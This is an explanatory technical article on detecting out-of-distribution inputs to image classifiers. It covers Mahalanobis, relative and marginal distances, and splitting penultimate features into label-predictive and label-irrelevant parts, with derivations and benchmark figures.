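# Splitting a classifier's features into label-predictive and label-irrelevant parts to detect out-of-distribution inputs

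## What are penultimate features, and how do they reveal unfamiliar inputs?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, even when none of the classes fits. For example, a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label a photo of a house number as one of those ten. The photo is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it comes from a class or source outside the training data. In-distribution (ID) inputs resemble the training data and belong to one of its classes. OOD detection is the task of identifying OOD inputs.

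Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors need no new network because they use numbers the classifier already computes. The most informative of these are the penultimate features, the vector z that the network produces just before its last layer. One family of methods splits z into a label-predictive part, which carries information about the class, and a label-irrelevant part, which is meant to carry none. These methods then compute a separate OOD score for each part.

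### From an image to a predicted class

A ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, can be trained on CIFAR-10 to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. Each photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns those numbers into a vector z of length 512. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) lists longer vectors for other networks: 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50, 768 for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 1,024 for the transformer Swin-B.

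The last layer is linear. It consists of a matrix W with one row of weights per class and a vector b of biases, and it outputs the logits ℓ = Wz + b, one number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. With three classes and logits of 9, 4 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003. The exponential turns modest gaps between logits into large ratios between probabilities, and the probabilities must sum to one, so none is left for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted class got an average probability of 91%.

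The step from z to the logits also discards a lot of information. It reduces 512 numbers to ten, so two inputs can have identical logits but quite different features.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes one OOD score per input and compares it with a threshold. Sign conventions differ, but here a higher score always means the input is more like the training data, so the detector accepts inputs above the threshold and flags the rest. Practitioners usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%, which requires no OOD examples.

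Researchers mostly report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that are accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose there are twenty ID images. One scores 5, and the others score 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 29. Four OOD images score 2, 8, 10 and 15.5. A threshold of 11 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts one of the four OOD images, the one at 15.5, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC compares every ID image with every OOD image, which makes 80 pairs. The ID image scores higher in 20 pairs with the OOD image at 2, 19 with the one at 8, 19 with the one at 10 and 14 with the one at 15.5. That is 72 of 80 pairs, so AUROC is 90%.

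FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC on the whole ranking, so one can improve while the other worsens. FPR95 values also aren't always comparable between papers, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some forty detection methods, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. AUROC is the same under either convention.

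### Near and far test sets

To test a detector, researchers take one dataset as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and the detector has to flag images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. An image's class determines whether it is OOD in these tests, so a blurry photo of a dog still counts as ID for a classifier trained to recognize dogs.

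Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs differ greatly from them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, and SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), Textures and Places365 (scenes) in the far group. CIFAR-100 is hard to tell apart from CIFAR-10 because both come from the same collection of tiny photographs, so their pictures share a style and differ only in the objects shown. Some of those objects are also similar, such as the streetcars in CIFAR-100 and the trucks in CIFAR-10.

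For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of species), Textures and OpenImage-O. This grouping has a weaker basis, because with 1,000 classes Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which images are semantically close. They instead grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and labelled the easier ones far. The grouping also varies between papers. For example, Yang and colleagues add ImageNet-O to the near group.

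### Four baseline scores

Four simple scores recur as baselines. Two use the logits and two use z directly.

The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the largest of the class probabilities:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c \, p_c$$

This score measures how much higher the classifier rates its top class than the others. As the noise example shows, the raw value doesn't reliably reflect real confidence. The score can still detect OOD inputs because they tend to get lower values than ID inputs, and detection depends only on the ranking.

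The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is the log-sum-exp of the logits (strictly, the negative of the energy):

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

The energy score measures how large the logits are overall, and in practice it is close to the largest one. Softmax loses this information. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with nearly equal maximum probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, whose energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD sets, switching from softmax to energy cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% on a CIFAR-10 network. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on SVHN it fell slightly even though FPR95 improved.

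The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. From the training features one computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class, and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features scatter around their own class means. Then

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

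This measures the squared distance from z to the nearest class mean, in units of the features' spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues motivate it with the known result that if every class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax over a linear layer. The converse doesn't hold, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a normality test on real features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and the classes failed it.

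Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, written ẑ, and finds the k-th closest training vector:

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The k-th nearest neighbour distance measures how sparse the training data are around the input. With k = 50 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.15%, against 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. Mahalanobis distance did much better on SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%) but much worse on Places365 (83.50% against 47.84%).

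Zhang and colleagues ran all four under the same protocol, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over the test sets in each group.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
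| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

No score is best everywhere. The nearest-neighbour distance leads on CIFAR-10 but falls behind both logit scores on near-OOD ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance is only a little better than guessing. A single distance over all the features can therefore miss inputs that a cruder score catches. Far-OOD inputs are easier to detect in every row here, but there are exceptions elsewhere. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, maximum softmax probability reached 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group.

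### Directions in feature space

A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and splitting it means sorting the directions of that space into two groups. *Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (Huang, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2021) illustrates this with two classes in a plane, which form round clouds centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). You can identify a point's class from its horizontal coordinate, while its vertical coordinate is irrelevant.

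The horizontal axis is a subspace: a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, that contains every combination of its own directions. The projection of a point onto a subspace is the closest point inside it, so (3, 1.4) projects to (3, 0). What remains is (0, 1.4). It lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to the subspace. For a subspace with a single direction w, the two pieces are

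$$z_{\parallel} = \frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w, \qquad z_{\perp} = z - z_{\parallel}$$

and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the squared length of z. Nothing is lost in the split. In this picture $z_{\parallel}$ is the label-predictive part and $z_{\perp}$ the label-irrelevant part. An OOD cloud centred at (3, 1.4), directly above one of the classes, stands out only vertically. A cloud centred at (1.6, 0), between the two class centres, stands out only horizontally.

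A real network's feature axes are unlabelled, but the class directions would be easy to see under neural collapse, an idealised end state of training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of network on seven image datasets and continued well after the training error reached zero. The features of each class drew together towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with those angles as large as possible. The rows of W lined up with these means, and the classifier in effect picked the class with the nearest mean. For C classes, the cosine between any two centred means tends to −1/(C−1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees. Ten such means span only nine dimensions, so in a fully collapsed ten-class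 ResNet-18 the class information would occupy nine of the 512 feature dimensions.

Neural collapse is only partial in real networks. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes the collapse as gradual, with signs appearing before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does not hold on test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A detector works on new images, so the features it receives still vary somewhat within each class.

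### Whitening, rotation and what they leave unchanged

The clouds in the toy plane are round. If we stretch one centred at the origin so that its standard deviation is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in Euclidean distance. In Mahalanobis distance, the first is 1 unit away and the second is 4, because a vertical deviation of that size is far more unusual.

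Whitening removes the difference by changing the coordinates. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by 2 and the vertical one by 0.5 makes the stretched cloud round, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. The two points move to (1, 0) and (0, 4), so their Euclidean distances are now 1 and 4. In general, Euclidean distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it, provided that both use the same covariance. For features with correlated coordinates, the whitening map is $z \mapsto \Sigma^{-1/2} z$, or any rotation of the result. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024) notes that whitened data stay white under every rotation, so whitening alone does not single out a particular set of axes.

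A rotation turns the whole space rigidly about the origin. In matrix form it is an R with $R^\top R = I$. Write d = z − μ for the offset of an input from a class mean. After the rotation the offset is Rd, and its squared length is $d^\top R^\top R\, d = d^\top d$, so Euclidean distance is the same as before. For Mahalanobis distance the covariance rotates along with the data and becomes $R\Sigma R^\top$. Then

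$$(Rd)^\top (R\Sigma R^\top)^{-1} (Rd) = d^\top R^\top R\,\Sigma^{-1} R^\top R\, d = d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$$

and again nothing has changed. The nearest-neighbour score survives too, since it depends only on lengths and distances. So do the logits, as long as W turns with the features.

If a method rotates the features and then reports a better AUROC, the gain must come from dropping some of the new coordinates, weighting them unequally or applying a different rule to each group, not from the rotation itself. Splitting the vector in two isn't enough on its own. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance to a class mean is a sum of squares, so scoring two groups of coordinates separately against the same mean and adding the results with equal weight gives the original squared Mahalanobis distance.

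## Why does one distance over all the features miss some inputs?

A single Mahalanobis distance can work well on one OOD set and poorly on another with the same classifier. Huang and colleagues tested this with a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer) trained on CIFAR-10, scoring its penultimate features with the plain distance and two variants, the marginal and the relative distance. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over five randomly initialised models.

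| Distance | SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (plain) | 97.96 | 75.75 |
| Marginal | 96.07 | 60.10 |
| Relative | 95.43 | 90.97 |

The plain distance is the best of the three on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it trails the relative distance by 15 points. All three use the same features, so those features contain the information needed to flag most CIFAR-100 images, and the plain distance obscures it.

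### The marginal and relative distances

Write the squared distance from z to the mean of class c as

$$M_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

so that the plain score is $-\min_c M_c(z)$. As before, Σ is the within-class covariance shared by all classes.

The marginal distance comes from Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* They wondered why the plain distance works at all, since real classes don't share one covariance. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they sorted the feature directions by variance. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. Yet a distance computed on those 503 directions alone detected SVHN with an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly above the 93.92% of the full distance. If directions that barely help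 classification do most of the detecting, the class labels may be unnecessary. So they fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels:

$$M_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

Here μ₀ is the mean of all the training features and Σ₀ is their covariance around it. The marginal score is $-M_0(z)$. On SVHN it scored 93.92%, the same as the plain distance.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, had the opposite problem in mind. They found that the plain distance often fails on near-OOD inputs, and they subtracted the marginal distance from it:

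$$S_{\text{rel}} = -\min_c \,\bigl[M_c(z) - M_0(z)\bigr]$$

Since $M_0$ is the same for every class, subtracting it doesn't change which class is nearest. The plain score is therefore exactly the sum of the relative and marginal scores. This sum performs better than either score alone on SVHN, but it performs between them on CIFAR-100 because the marginal score there is close to chance.

Ren and colleagues justify the subtraction as a likelihood ratio. Up to a constant, $M_c - M_0$ equals $-2\log\left(p_c(z)/p_0(z)\right)$, where $p_c(z)$ is the density of z under class c and $p_0(z)$ is its density under the background Gaussian. An input gets a low score when no class fits it better than the background does.

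Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, offer another justification. They model each input as coming from either a known class or a new one, and show that the relative score closely tracks the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class when classes are tight compared with the overall spread and contain many examples. For CIFAR-10, they assumed that the means of new classes scatter like those of known classes, and the model's average AUROCs matched those of the relative distance to two decimal places.

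Under that assumption, if the known classes don't differ along some direction, a new class won't differ from them there either. This is plausible for a new kind of animal photographed in the same style, but much less so for a house number.

### Which directions cancel

The total covariance is Σ₀ = Σ + B, where Σ is the within-class covariance and B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, weighted by class size. To see what the subtraction removes, we first whiten the features with Σ, so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity. We then rotate the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of B, which makes B diagonal.

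Linderman and colleagues use almost the same construction before they fit their models. They whiten with Σ₀, then rotate so that the within-class covariance is diagonal, which gives the same axes with a different scale on each. They note that such maps do not change the relative distance.

Let $b_i$ be the variance of the class means along axis i, in units of the within-class variance. The two distances become

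$$M_c = \sum_i (z_i-\mu_{c,i})^2, \qquad M_0 = \sum_i \frac{(z_i-\mu_{0,i})^2}{1+b_i}$$

If $b_i = 0$, every class mean has the same i-th coordinate as the overall mean, so both sums contain the same i-th term and it cancels. The relative distance therefore splits the features implicitly, by giving zero weight to every direction along which the class means agree.

Most directions cancel when there are far fewer classes than features. The centred means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, so with 512 features, at least 503 directions cancel for ten classes and at least 413 for 100 classes.

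The directions that survive don't all count equally. With the overall mean at the origin, completing the square gives, for each axis with $b_i > 0$,

$$(z_i-\mu_{c,i})^2 - \frac{z_i^2}{1+b_i} = \frac{b_i}{1+b_i}\left[z_i - \left(1+\tfrac{1}{b_i}\right)\mu_{c,i}\right]^2 - \frac{\mu_{c,i}^2}{b_i}$$

The weight in front is 0.9 when $b_i$ is 9 and only 0.09 when $b_i$ is 0.1, so the split is gradual. The formula also measures the distance to a point somewhat further out than the class mean, so an input on the inner side of the mean, towards the other classes, gets a worse score than one equally far from the mean on the outer side.

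The marginal distance does roughly the reverse, weighting each axis by $1/(1+b_i)$, which is 1 where the class means are equal and small where they are far apart. When the classes are well separated, this distance is close to one computed on the label-irrelevant part alone.

Ren and colleagues observed the cancellation on a Wide ResNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They split the plain distance into contributions along the eigenvectors of Σ, ordered from largest to smallest variance. OOD images were clearly further away on average in the first 120 directions. In the rest, ID and OOD images had similar distances, which still made up a large share of the total. Computing the relative distance in each direction shrank the later contributions almost to zero, and AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. The 120 directions are close in number to the 99 that 100 class means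 can span, although the eigenvectors of Σ need not line up with those 99.

A result from Linderman and colleagues also supports this. Their preprocessing also discards directions with almost no variance. On near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, it raised the plain distance's score from 84.28% to 85.41% and left the relative distance's score at 89.83%. An invertible change of coordinates cannot alter either distance, so the gain must come from the discarded directions or from rounding errors in them. Such directions largely cancel in the relative distance.

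### Adding the parts back together

In the same coordinates, put the axes with $b_i > 0$ in the label-predictive part and the rest in the label-irrelevant part. Write their squared distances as $M_c^{\text{pred}}$ and $M^{\text{irr}}$. The irrelevant distance needs no class index because all the class means agree there. So

$$\min_c M_c(z) = \min_c M_c^{\text{pred}}(z) + M^{\text{irr}}(z)$$

Adding the two scores with equal weights therefore returns the original detector, even if each part chooses its own nearest class.

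Dividing the feature space more finely does not help either. *AP-OOD* (2026) writes the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum of squared one-dimensional projections, and notes that the covariance eigenvectors are only one of many sets of directions that give the same total.

A method can therefore beat the plain distance only if it weights the parts unequally, combines them non-linearly, or splits the features so that the equation no longer holds. One way to change the weights is to change the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this on a ResNet-18 and raises average AUROC over four near-OOD pairs from 68.78% to 79.83%.

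*MahaVar* (2026) uses a non-linear measure, the variance of the distances across classes. For ID inputs, one class is typically much closer than all the others, and the minimum distance alone doesn't show how large that gap is. The variance could also help because, by the equation above, $M^{\text{irr}}$ adds the same amount to the squared distance to every class, so the label-irrelevant part again cancels out.

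The equation fails for the principal component analysis (PCA) split that Huang and colleagues tested. PCA orders directions by total variance. On CIFAR-100, a distance on the top components reached 90.20% and one on the remaining components 83.77%, while the full distance reached only 75.75%. If the full distance were the exact sum of the two, and the scores were roughly normal, it could not do worse than the weaker part. One likely reason is that principal components are uncorrelated over the whole training set but can still be correlated within a class. Scoring the two groups separately ignores those correlations, so it changes the distance as well as dividing it. Part of any gain from such a split may come from this change rather than from separating class information.

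### A small loss in two dimensions

The effect is mildest in the two-class plane from Huang and colleagues, where one OOD cloud is displaced vertically from a class and the other horizontally. The Mahalanobis distance detects each cloud with an AUROC of 94% when computed over both axes, and 98% when computed over only the axis along which that cloud is displaced.

On the wrong axis the result is 34% for one cloud and 36% for the other, well below guessing. The cause is the spread of the clouds. Huang and colleagues print covariances of 0.5 times the identity for the ID classes and 0.3 times the identity for the OOD clouds, though their AUROCs only make sense if these numbers are standard deviations. Along the wrong axis the OOD cloud has the same centre as the class but is narrower, so its points tend to lie closer to the class mean than genuine ID points do. For two centred normal variables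 with standard deviations 0.3 and 0.5, the chance that the first is further from zero is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 34\%$$

The figure would be about 42% if 0.5 and 0.3 were variances, and exactly 50% if the spreads were equal. A part that carries no signal is therefore harmless only if OOD inputs vary as much in it as ID inputs do.

### How irrelevant directions dilute a shift

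The loss grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose the features have been whitened, and an OOD input sits at a distance δ from the nearest class mean, on top of the usual noise. For an ID input, the squared distance to its class mean is the sum of D squared standard normal variables. This is a chi-square variable with mean D and variance 2D. The shift adds δ² to the mean and 4δ² to the variance. If we treat both distances as normal, the chance that the OOD input is further away is

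$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{D+\delta^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The shift contributes the same δ² however many dimensions there are, but every extra dimension adds noise.

Ren and colleagues simulated an extreme case. Two classes in 1,024 dimensions differ only in the first coordinate, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3 in that coordinate, each eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so a histogram of the first coordinate clearly separates them from the two classes. The plain distance reached 83.13% in the simulation, which matches the formula's value of about 83% for δ = 8 and D = 1,024. The relative distance reached 100% because the other 1,023 coordinates cancel.

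Huang and colleagues use a milder shift in 128 dimensions. Each of ten classes has its mean at 10 on a different one of the first ten axes and at zero on all the others, and the covariance is the identity. One kind of OOD input has its mean at 5 on one of those ten axes, halfway between a class mean and the origin, which is a label-predictive shift with δ = 5. The other kind is shifted 5 units from a class mean along one of the remaining 118 axes, so the shift has the same length but is label-irrelevant.

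On all 128 dimensions, the formula gives 25/(2√153) ≈ 1.01, so the AUROC is about 84% for either shift. On the ten label-predictive dimensions alone, it gives 25/(2√35) ≈ 2.11, an AUROC of about 98% for the label-predictive shift. On the other 118 alone, it gives 25/(2√143) ≈ 1.05, an AUROC of about 85% for the label-irrelevant shift. Huang and colleagues report 83.95%, 99.13% and 84.41% in these three cases. The approximation is least accurate on the ten dimensions, where the chi-square distribution is noticeably skewed.

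Although the two shifts are equally long, the split helps far more with detecting the label-predictive one. Dropping 118 noisy dimensions adds about 14 points for that shift, while dropping ten adds less than one point for the label-irrelevant shift. So in this setting, pooling all the features into one distance mostly hurts detection of the label-predictive shift, which matches the poor result on CIFAR-100.

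### What reweighting gains and costs

Nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, so a detector needs both parts. One remedy is to standardise the two distances before adding them, by subtracting each distance's mean over ID inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. In the 128-dimensional example, the standard deviations are √20 ≈ 4.5 for the label-predictive part and √236 ≈ 15.4 for the label-irrelevant part. Standardising therefore cuts the weight of the label-irrelevant distance to about 0.29 times that of the label-predictive distance. The same normal approximation gives the following AUROCs in percent, including those for the relative and marginal distances.

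| Score | Label-predictive shift | Label-irrelevant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full distance | 84 | 84 |
| Label-predictive part only | 98 | 50 |
| Label-irrelevant part only | 50 | 85 |
| Sum of the standardised parts | 97 | 78 |
| Relative distance | 99 | 50 |
| Marginal distance | 43 | 85 |

Standardising raises AUROC by about 13 points on the label-predictive shift and lowers it by about 6 on the label-irrelevant one. On an even mixture of the two kinds of input, AUROC rises from 84% to 87%. Halving the weight of the label-irrelevant distance is a gentler correction and gives 94% and 82% on the two shifts. Lowering this weight always helps with the label-predictive shift and always hurts with the label-irrelevant one, so the best value depends on the mix of OOD inputs, which can't be determined from the training data.

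The last two rows resemble the results on real images. The relative distance does slightly better on the label-predictive shift than the ten dimensions alone, because the shifted inputs lie on the inner side of a class mean, where the relative distance is larger. It misses the label-irrelevant shift completely. The marginal distance does worse than guessing on the label-predictive shift because those inputs lie closer to the overall mean than ID inputs do. CIFAR-100 images probably also fall between the CIFAR-10 classes, which would explain why the marginal distance reached only 60.10% on them.

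The analogy is weaker for SVHN, where a relative distance of 95.43% means that house numbers also differ strongly in the label-predictive part. The label-irrelevant part added at most a few points for that classifier.

### The same comparison on other classifiers

Other researchers have compared these distances on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and the gaps vary widely. The figures are AUROC in percent.

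| Classifier | OOD set | Plain | Relative | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.75 | 90.97 | 60.10 |
| Wide ResNet, Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 83.81 |
| ResNet-18, Linderman and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 84.63 | 88.83 | – |
| Wide ResNet, Huang and colleagues | SVHN | 97.96 | 95.43 | 96.07 |
| ResNet-18, Linderman and colleagues | SVHN | 90.19 | 92.25 | – |
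| ResNet, Kamoi and Kobayashi | SVHN | 93.92 | – | 93.92 |

The relative distance outperforms the plain distance in every CIFAR-100 result, but the gap ranges from 1 to 15 points. Two of these results use the same architecture, a Wide ResNet 28-10, so the training procedure must account for much of the variation. The plain distance does unusually badly in the result with the 15-point gap.

The plain distance's advantage on far-OOD inputs looks less reliable on the ResNet-18, where the relative distance also does better on SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the relative distance scores 85.10% on SVHN, against 70.24% for the plain distance, and it leads on every other test set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the plain distance leads only on Textures, by 92.69% to 92.23%, and only before Linderman and colleagues preprocess the features. Ignoring the label-irrelevant part can in principle discard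 useful signal, but on these classifiers it mostly removed noise.

The derivation predicts a smaller difference on ImageNet. A thousand class means can span 999 directions, more than the 768 features of a ViT-B/16, so none of those features has to cancel. On that network, Linderman and colleagues measured 78.97% for the plain distance and 80.03% for the relative distance on near-OOD sets, and 92.57% and 92.59% on far-OOD sets. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared the two distances on twelve transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and both averaged an FPR95 of 37.2%.

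Fine-tuning seems to matter more than the number of classes. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance helped most on models pretrained on other data and never fine-tuned on ImageNet. The number of classes is the same for these models as for fine-tuned ones, so exact cancellation can't explain the gains. The gradual weight $b_i/(1+b_i)$ might explain them, because these models weren't trained to separate the ImageNet classes, so $b_i$ is probably small in many directions.

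Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Before fine-tuning, a ViT-B/16 reached 67.19% with the plain distance and 79.91% with the relative distance. After fine-tuning, it reached 94.42% with the plain distance and 93.09% with the relative distance. A language model that sorts user requests by intent changed in a similar way, rising from 75.48% to 97.92% with the plain distance and from 91.98% to 97.62% with the relative distance.

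Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling ID from OOD inputs. If so, many useful features lie outside the directions that separate the classes. When they fine-tuned the ViT on CIFAR-10, the plain distance scored 99.87% on CIFAR-100 and the relative distance 98.82%. CIFAR-10's ten class means span at most nine directions, so the relative distance cancels at least 759 of the 768 feature directions. Since the plain distance scored higher, the cancelled directions together must have carried some signal.

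Their one clear exception is a task with bacterial DNA sequences, where the OOD inputs come from classes absent from training. The plain distance reached 66.19% early in training, then fell to 53.10% as training accuracy climbed from 88.59% to 99.96%. The relative distance improved as accuracy rose and ended at 68.98%. Evidently, the plain distance can work worse on the features of a better classifier.

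### Failures that a split does not explain

The plain distance has another weakness besides dilution. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute its uneven results across models to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary so much that a single Gaussian covariance fits badly. Scaling every vector to length one consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection in their tests on 44 models. On Janiak and colleagues' twelve transformers, the same scaling lowered average FPR95 from 37.2% to 36.0% for the plain distance and from 37.2% to 36.1% for the relative distance. These similar gains suggest that scaling fixes a problem separate from dilution.

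The shared covariance is another problem. Linderman and colleagues found that the covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differ by more than sampling error would produce. Compared with the relative distance, giving each class its own full covariance raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.83% to 90.63%. On ImageNet it lowered AUROC from 80.03% to 70.66%, probably because each class has too few images to estimate a full covariance accurately.

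Even in a single direction, a large average difference between ID and OOD inputs doesn't guarantee good detection. Janiak and colleagues measured this difference along each eigenvector of Σ for two versions of the transformer BEiT v2. The version with larger differences in many directions detected OOD inputs no better than the other, and sometimes worse. They also found that the most useful directions vary between models. On a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, detection worked best using mainly the low-variance directions, whereas Ren and colleagues had found the signal for detection in the 120 directions with the most variance.

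## What would a perfect split be, and can it be learned?

The most useful feature directions differ between models, so a fixed rule about variance may put class information in the wrong part. A stricter approach defines the two parts by how much information each contains about the label. Huang and colleagues gave such a definition and trained a small network to approximate the split.

### Three conditions

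Mutual information, written I(a; b), is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, usually measured in bits. It is zero exactly when a and b are independent. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty about the label is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so no feature vector can provide more information than that about the label. The conditional version, I(a; b | y), is the information a gives about b once the label y is known.

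Suppose an invertible map turns z into two shorter vectors, u for the label-predictive part and v for the label-irrelevant part. The map loses nothing, because running it backwards recovers z. The split is perfect if

$$I(v;y)=0, \qquad I(u;y)=I(z;y), \qquad I(u;v\mid y)=0$$

In words, v carries no information about the label, u carries exactly as much as z does, and u and v are independent within each class. Suppose v encodes a photo's brightness, and bright photos of dogs get higher dog logits than dark ones. The first two conditions could still hold, but the third would fail.

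The second condition follows from the other two. The chain rule breaks the information that v gives about the pair (u, y) into two terms, neither of which can be negative, and it works in either order:

$$I(v;u,y) = I(v;y)+I(v;u\mid y) = I(v;u)+I(v;y\mid u)$$

The first and third conditions make the middle expression zero. The right-hand expression is then zero as well, and so is each of its terms. In particular I(v; y | u) = 0, which means that v adds nothing about the label once u is known. Since the map is invertible,

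$$I(z;y) = I(u,v;y) = I(u;y)+I(v;y\mid u) = I(u;y)$$

and u keeps everything that z reveals about the label.

All three conditions concern ID data, so they don't determine where OOD inputs will land. They also have an awkward consequence for scoring. In a perfect split, v has the same distribution in every class and doesn't depend on u, so

$$\log p(u,v\mid y) = \log p(u\mid y) + \log p(v)$$

Adding the two log-densities with equal weight therefore gives the log-density of the whole, as it did for Mahalanobis distances. So even with a perfect split, a plain sum is no better than scoring the whole directly, although the separate scores could still show which part made an input look unusual.

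### Why a rotation may not be enough

The third condition rules out a case that the first allows. In this case, a and b are the results of two fair coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1. The label is their exclusive-or, so one class contains the pairs that match and the other contains those that differ. If u is a and v is b, the first condition holds, because b alone gives no information about the label. The same is true of a, even though a and b together determine the label. The third condition fails because, within a class, each result determines the other.

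Rotating the axes doesn't help. The coins a and b are each 1 or −1, and after a rotation by an angle θ the second coordinate is v = b cos θ − a sin θ. Its absolute value is |cos θ − sin θ| when the coins agree and |cos θ + sin θ| when they differ. These are equal only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. At any other angle, v alone determines the label, which violates the first condition. At multiples of 90 degrees, each part is one of the coins, possibly with its sign flipped, which violates the second.

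A simple non-linear map, which sends (a, b) to (ab, b), succeeds. The product ab is +1 when the coins agree and −1 when they differ, so it gives the label exactly, and b is still a fair coin within each class. The map is invertible because multiplying ab by b gives back a. It swaps the two lower corners of the square and leaves the upper two in place. If the corners were small clouds of points, a smooth twist of the lower half of the plane would have the same effect.

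Penultimate features are an easier case than the coins. The classifier's last layer is linear, so training has already arranged z so that linear functions of it identify the class. The coins are a better model of what might be left in v, where class information can remain in combinations that no linear function can detect.

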